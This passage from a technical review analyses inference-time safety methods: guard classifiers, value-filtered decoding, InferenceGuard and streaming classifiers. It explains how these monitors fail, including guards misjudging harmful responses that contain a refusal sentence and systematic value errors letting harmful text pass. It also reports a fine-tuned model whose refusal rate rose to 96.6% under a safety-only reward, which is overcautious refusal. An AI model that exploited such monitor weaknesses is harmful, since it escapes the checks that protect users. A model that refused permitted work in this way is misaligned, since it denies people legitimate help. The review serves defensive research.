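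| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4 billion | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The Aegis2 dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse, such as by explaining a danger or offering other help. The two guards trained on it showed little reaction specific to refusal sentences. This fits the training-data explanation, although the guards also differ in other ways. The effect of a refusal sentence also appeared when it came in the middle or at the end of the response.

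The guards also err toward missing harm on unmodified text. On the same test set, the five guards caught between 65% and 76% of the harmful responses. The reported scores imply that each guard had more misses than false alarms, with about 92 misses and 29 false alarms for WildGuard. This balance depends on the mix of harmful and harmless responses in the test set. The study didn't measure whether guards miss harm more often when the wording is unfamiliar.

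Overestimating a response's reward by x multiplies its weight in a steered model by exp(x/β). With a penalty of 5 for harm and β = 1, a harmful response that passes as harmless gets 148 times the weight it should have. Steering toward such a guard would favour responses that combine a refusal with harmful content, if the base model writes them at all. Feng and colleagues inserted the sentences themselves and did not steer a model, so we don't know how often steering would produce such responses.

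They also reduced the error without retraining, by suppressing a small set of internal components in each guard. Across seven guards, sentences at the beginning then changed 3.4% of verdicts on average, down from 16.4%. Accuracy on unmodified responses stayed about the same, so a guard like WildGuard would still miss about a third of the harmful ones.

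## Tests of value guidance for safety

Few safety tests use token guidance in its exact form. Most apply a cut-off to the estimated value, rejecting a token, a block of text or a whole response if the estimated risk is too high. Such a system can fail by letting harm through or by changing responses that would have been harmless anyway.

### Value-filtered decoding

Let h(s) again be the probability that the base model's response ends safely after prefix s. *Value-filtered decoding*, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, removes every next token for which this probability is below a threshold c. The other tokens keep their base probabilities, rescaled to add up to one:

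π_c(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) / Z_c(s) if h(sa) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z_c(s) is the total probability, under the base model, of the tokens that meet the threshold. Of all the rules that avoid tokens below the threshold, this one stays closest to the base model's next-token probabilities in KL divergence.

The filter doesn't sample from the target distribution. In the earlier two-token example, h is 0.5 after A and 0.95 after B, and exact guidance would pick A 67.8% of the time. With c = 0.3, both tokens pass the filter and A keeps its base probability of 80%. With c = 0.55, only B passes, so the filter never picks A.

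Einbinder and colleagues prove that with exact values, the filtered model is at least as safe as the base model, and that its probability of a safe ending never falls below c. In fact, if the prompt itself passes the filter, exact values guarantee that every response is safe at any threshold above zero. A complete response has an h of either 0 or 1, so any such threshold blocks the last token of every unsafe response. Another token that passes is always available, because h(s) is the average of h over the next tokens. The lowest threshold blocks the fewest safe responses, so a higher one is useful only as a margin for errors in the estimates.

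### A limit on unnecessary interventions

An intervention is unnecessary if the base model's response would have been safe but h drops below c somewhere along the way. With exact values, the share of safe responses that this affects is at most

c/(1 − c) · (1 − P)/P

where P is the share of the base model's responses that are safe. If 86% are safe, the limit is 4% for c = 0.2, 16% for c = 0.5 and 65% for c = 0.8. It doesn't depend on the length of the responses.

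The limit follows from the definition of h. If each response is stopped as soon as h drops below c, less than a share c of the stopped responses would have ended safely. There are therefore fewer than c/(1 − c) safe responses for each unsafe one among those stopped, and unsafe responses make up 1 − P of all responses. Einbinder and colleagues derive the limit from a martingale. Among safe responses, the odds of harm, (1 − h)/h, stay constant on average from one token to the next, so Ville's inequality limits the share of safe responses in which these odds ever rise far above their starting value.

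This argument fails for a learned value. If the value model outputs 0.4 at prefixes where the true probability of a safe ending is 0.9, a filter with threshold c = 0.5 stops those responses, even though 90% of them would have been safe. Random errors are also a problem because the filter checks every token. If each token of a safe response had an independent 1% chance of a spurious low estimate, the filter would disturb 99% of safe responses of 500 tokens.

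### Conformal calibration

Einbinder and colleagues restore a guarantee by choosing the threshold from data. They take n safe responses that the base model wrote to new prompts and record the lowest estimate along each. A filter with threshold c would have intervened in the responses whose lowest estimate is below c. For a tolerated rate α of unnecessary interventions, they choose the highest c for which the number of such responses is at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

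With 860 safe responses and α = 5%, the threshold is the 43rd-lowest of the recorded minimums. The minimum of a new safe response from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 861, so its probability of falling below the threshold is at most 43/861, or just under 5%. Statisticians call this *conformal risk control*. In the experiments, the measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed α.

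The guarantee holds for any value model because it concerns only how often the filter disturbs safe responses. Even a value model that produced random numbers would satisfy it, without making the outputs safer. The rate is also an average over prompts, so if 5% of the safe responses answer medical questions, a filter with α = 5% could disturb all of those and no others. If users start sending different prompts, such as jailbreaks, the calibration responses no longer represent responses to the new prompts.

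Calibration also corrects for a value model that overstates risks without changing their order. The filter uses only that order, so the threshold changes but the decisions stay the same. Token guidance, however, needs the correct ratios between estimates.

### Thresholds and exponential weights

Einbinder and colleagues compare the filter with guidance that multiplies each base probability by exp(λĥ), where ĥ is the estimated probability of a safe ending and λ sets the strength. This is the mean-value guidance of Mudgal and colleagues, which the paper calls controlled decoding. If no estimate is off by more than η, the total variation distance between the estimated and exact next-token probabilities is at most

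tanh(λη/2)

Errors can reach this limit if some set of tokens has a combined probability of exactly 1/(1 + exp(λη)). With errors of up to 0.1, the limit is 0.01 for λ = 0.2, 0.10 for λ = 2 and 0.46 for λ = 10.

For the filter, only tokens within η of the threshold matter. Let M₊ be the base probability of tokens that should pass by less than this margin, and M₋ that of tokens that should narrowly fail. The worst-case distance is the larger of

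M₊/Z_c and M₋/(Z_c − M₊ + M₋)

If no token is close to the threshold, the distance is zero, however strongly the filter steers, but otherwise it can be as large as 1. Suppose c = 0.5 and two tokens have true values of 0.52 and 0.48. The exact filter always picks the better token. If errors of 0.03 change the estimates to 0.49 and 0.51, the filter always picks the worse one. With exponential weights and λ = 10, the same errors would produce a distance of at most 0.15.

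This case isn't unusual, because the values of sibling tokens average to the value of the current prefix. If a response drifts slowly toward the threshold, most of its candidate tokens will be near the threshold at the same time. The mistake does little harm at any one token, though, because the tokens that the filter confuses are almost equally safe.

A rule that ignores the value has a worst-case distance of zero, so a small distance alone does not make a rule good. Einbinder and colleagues therefore also compare how safe the chosen tokens are. They assume errors that push every estimate toward the threshold, and choose λ at each step so that the average estimate equals c. In simulations with 50 tokens, the filter picked safer tokens in all ten settings. Much of this lead is not caused by errors, but by the filter requiring every token to reach c, while the exponential rule requires only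 the average to reach it. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c = 0.65, the filter's lead is about 0.18 without errors. It was 0.17 with errors of 0.05, and 0.11 with errors of 0.2. When most values were near the threshold, the lead was only about 0.04.

### What the filter achieved

The experiments used three base models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three public datasets with many harmful requests. The value model was a three-layer network that took the base model's hidden states as input. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 16 or 24 sampled responses to each of 5,000 prompts.

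The comparison included controlled decoding, ARGS, and CARDS, which accepts candidate tokens with a probability that rises with their estimated value. All of them used the same value model, so differences in the results reflect the decision rules, not the quality of the estimates. At similar levels of safety, the filter's responses were the closest to the base model's. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar to or better than the others' on two datasets, but no better on PKU-SafeRLHF.

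The table shows the filter's results on HH-RLHF. The base model's responses were harmless 84% of the time.

| Tolerated rate of unnecessary interventions (α) | Responses left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

The judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful, so some of the fall in the last column is intended.

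The most surprising result is in the top row, where the filter changed about 17% of the responses but the share of harmless responses did not rise. At most about four of those 17 percentage points can have been safe responses, so the filter must have changed most of the unsafe ones. It seems to have replaced them mainly with other unsafe responses. A likely reason is that a low threshold takes effect late, when the response has already begun to comply, and accepts any token that is even slightly better. Safety clearly improved only with a threshold that could disturb a quarter or more of the safe responses.

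Einbinder and colleagues also show cases where the filter did harm. In one case, the prompt was a question about how to manipulate people emotionally. The base model's response included a warning against manipulation, while the filtered response contained a promise to help prevent it, followed by the start of a list of tactics.

Errors in the value model explain at least part of the shortfall, because exact values would have made every response safe. The researchers averaged the estimated probability of a safe ending over each quarter of a response and predicted harm if the average was below 0.5. The table shows the share of unsafe responses that this method detected.

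| Part of the response | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 69.7% | 78.0% | 53.0% |
| Second quarter | 75.3% | 78.5% | 71.3% |
| Third quarter | 77.5% | 78.5% | 66.1% |
| Last quarter | 68.5% | 75.9% | 59.1% |

The reported precision implies that the value model falsely flags 1% to 5% of safe responses. Even an exact value would miss some harm early in a response, but it would settle near 0 or 1 by the end. This model detected no more harm in the last quarter than in the second. Its predicted probabilities also differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, and this gap did not clearly shrink toward the end. The focal loss described earlier probably contributed to this.

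### Adding noise to the estimates

To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates at every token. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the standard deviation of the estimates along a response. The table shows the share of harmless responses.

| Dataset and method | Base model | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
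| HH-RLHF, filter | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
| HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 0.84 | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, controlled decoding | 0.76 | 0.795 | 0.830 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails, filter | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| BeaverTails, controlled decoding | 0.86 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.870 |

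The filter did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The standard errors are between 1.5 and 3 percentage points, so most changes along a row could be due to chance. Noise had its clearest effect on the filter, whose score fell from 0.935 to 0.850 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The noise had little effect on controlled decoding because the estimates had little influence on its choice of tokens. Controlled decoding ran with λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in the study. At this setting, the weights of two tokens can differ by a factor of at most exp(0.2), or 1.22, so a token that is certain to lead to harm keeps 82% of the weight of one that is certain to be safe. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 would typically change a token's weight by about 8%. Einbinder and colleagues chose this setting so that both methods would impose a similar average requirement on the estimates. They did not add noise at λ =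 10, where the theory predicts a much larger effect.

The filter's settings were strong by comparison. On PKU-SafeRLHF it ran with α = 85%, which left only 11.6% of responses unchanged, and the paper advises against values that high. The difference between 0.935 and 0.795 therefore mostly reflects strong versus weak steering.

None of the methods tested used desirability as the score for token guidance. For a target that excludes unsafe responses, such guidance would weight each token by ĥ itself, so a token with ĥ = 0.1 would get a ninth of the weight of one with ĥ = 0.9. Controlled decoding with λ = 0.2 gives the first token 85% of the second's weight. The results are therefore little evidence of how well guidance with soft values would work.

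Testing with random noise also reveals little about systematic errors. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a harmful token has a true value of 0.2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lets this token pass about 7% of the time, and the noise is different at the next token. A value model that always adds 0.35 to responses with a polite disclaimer lets the token pass every time, along with all the harmful tokens that follow. Drawing more candidates doesn't help, because they all share the same error.

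### One model as teacher and judge

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the responses used to train the value model and then judged whether the steered responses were safe. It was also one of the three base models. If it labels some kind of harmful response as safe, the value model learns the same error, and the test doesn't detect the error.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the judge with their own labels on 280 responses, half of them safe, and agreed with it on 256, or 91.4%. They had refined the judge's instructions by hand to improve agreement. The judge's 8.6% error rate is larger than the share of responses it still labeled unsafe under the stronger filter settings, about 4% to 7%. The improvement over the base model is probably real, but we can't tell from these tests how much harm remained. The researchers used a separate reward model to check the responses' general quality, but not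 their safety.

### Search with a safety budget

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each response a safety budget. Each token can use up some of this budget, and their method, InferenceGuard, tracks what is left. Once the budget runs out, the penalty becomes infinite. They prove that if the best sampler under this rule has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive probability of a violation would make the expected penalty infinite.

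The theorem assumes that a safe sampler exists, that the program finds the best one, and that the costs measure harm correctly and are never negative. In practice, the program approximates the best sampler with a search. It generates 128 candidate blocks of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter, and repeats. A value model with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on completed base-model responses, predicts whether a partial response will stay within the budget. Candidates with a predicted probability of 0.5 or less get a large penalty. If no candidate looks safe, the program tries again and avoids the tokens that failed.

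The tests used PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with two models of 7 billion parameters. Alpaca has no safety training, and Beaver does.

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: seconds per response | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 1.1 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Best of 200, with safety budget | 60.1% | 58 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beam search (128 candidates), with safety budget | 58.9% | 39 | 97.4% | 39 |
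| InferenceGuard without value model | 88.1% | 65 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with value model | 91.0% | 71 | 100% | 39 |

Most of the improvement came from the search and from scoring the safety of unfinished text directly. Predicting the safety of the finished text added about three percentage points for Alpaca and 0.3 for Beaver. Users would wait between 30 and 65 times as long for a response.

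The 100% figure shows only that the search satisfied the cost model, because Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the value model, guide the search and score the results. Responses can satisfy this cost model and still be poor. A version of ARGS that used it kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within the budget, but with an average reward of 0.01, compared with 5.83 for the base model, and the published examples are broken sentences that don't answer the prompts. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

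### Classifiers that read text as it appears

Streaming classifiers score a response while the model is still writing and can stop it partway. Their scores resemble value estimates, but developers often train them to judge the text so far rather than predict how it will end.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why a correct value estimate can be a bad score for a safety classifier. The paper describes a system, built at the AI company Anthropic, that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy would train the classifier to rate the opening as 50% harmful. That is correct for a value function but bad for a classifier that ends the response with a single flag, because the harmless conversation would stop as well.

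They therefore weight each token's loss by the exponential of its harm score, so tokens that the classifier rates as harmless add little to the loss. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. Both choices favour late detection, which is acceptable for stopping a response but in token guidance would cause the same problem as the delayed value in the earlier example.

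*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) came closer to estimating a value. To find where an unsafe response becomes unsafe, the team cut the response after each token and had several language models write new endings. They labelled a prefix unsafe only if at least 85% of the completed responses were unsafe or controversial and a judge that saw only the prefix agreed. The judge is meant to exclude harmless prefixes that tend to lead to unsafe endings, which are the cases where a value function would give an early warning.

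The streaming classifier flags a response after two consecutive bad tokens. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed harm and false alarms, averaged about two points below that of a version that reads the whole response. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 responses, and the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence 86% of the time. The classifier did worse on 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, where it detected the problem within 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

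A late warning is still useful if the program can delete text. The Qwen Team combined the classifier with a method that holds back 40 tokens, removes them when the classifier raises a flag, and tries again up to five times. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of safe responses from 47.5% to 85.7% and added an average wait of 70 tokens. For the same model with reasoning, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%. With a different judge, the first two figures were 64.7% and 95.7%, which are 17 and 10 points higher.

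Checking text also takes time. *SentGuard* (2026) checks a response in chunks of about ten tokens. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so 16 checks add 576 milliseconds if the model waits for each result. If the model keeps generating during the checks, almost all of the delay disappears, because each check finishes before the next chunk does. Token guidance can't save time this way because it needs the score before it chooses the token.

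### False refusals

Evaluations usually count a response as unsafe if a streaming classifier flags it at any point, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the length of the response, as it does for the value filter.

Measured rates can still be very low. Cunningham and colleagues ran their latest system in the background on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The original system had flagged 0.38%, but a newer version of the old design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the reduction came before the latest changes. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the latest system. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

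A system with a low average rate of false alarms can still have a high rate in particular fields. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the original system, reported false alarms on 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but on 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms. In the newer study, the probe on the model's activations also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

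The Qwen Team fine-tuned a model with a reward only for responses that their guard rated safe, and no penalty for refusals. Two judges rated 99.7% and 100% of the model's responses as safe, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and the same judges rated 86.5% and 98.1% of the responses as safe.
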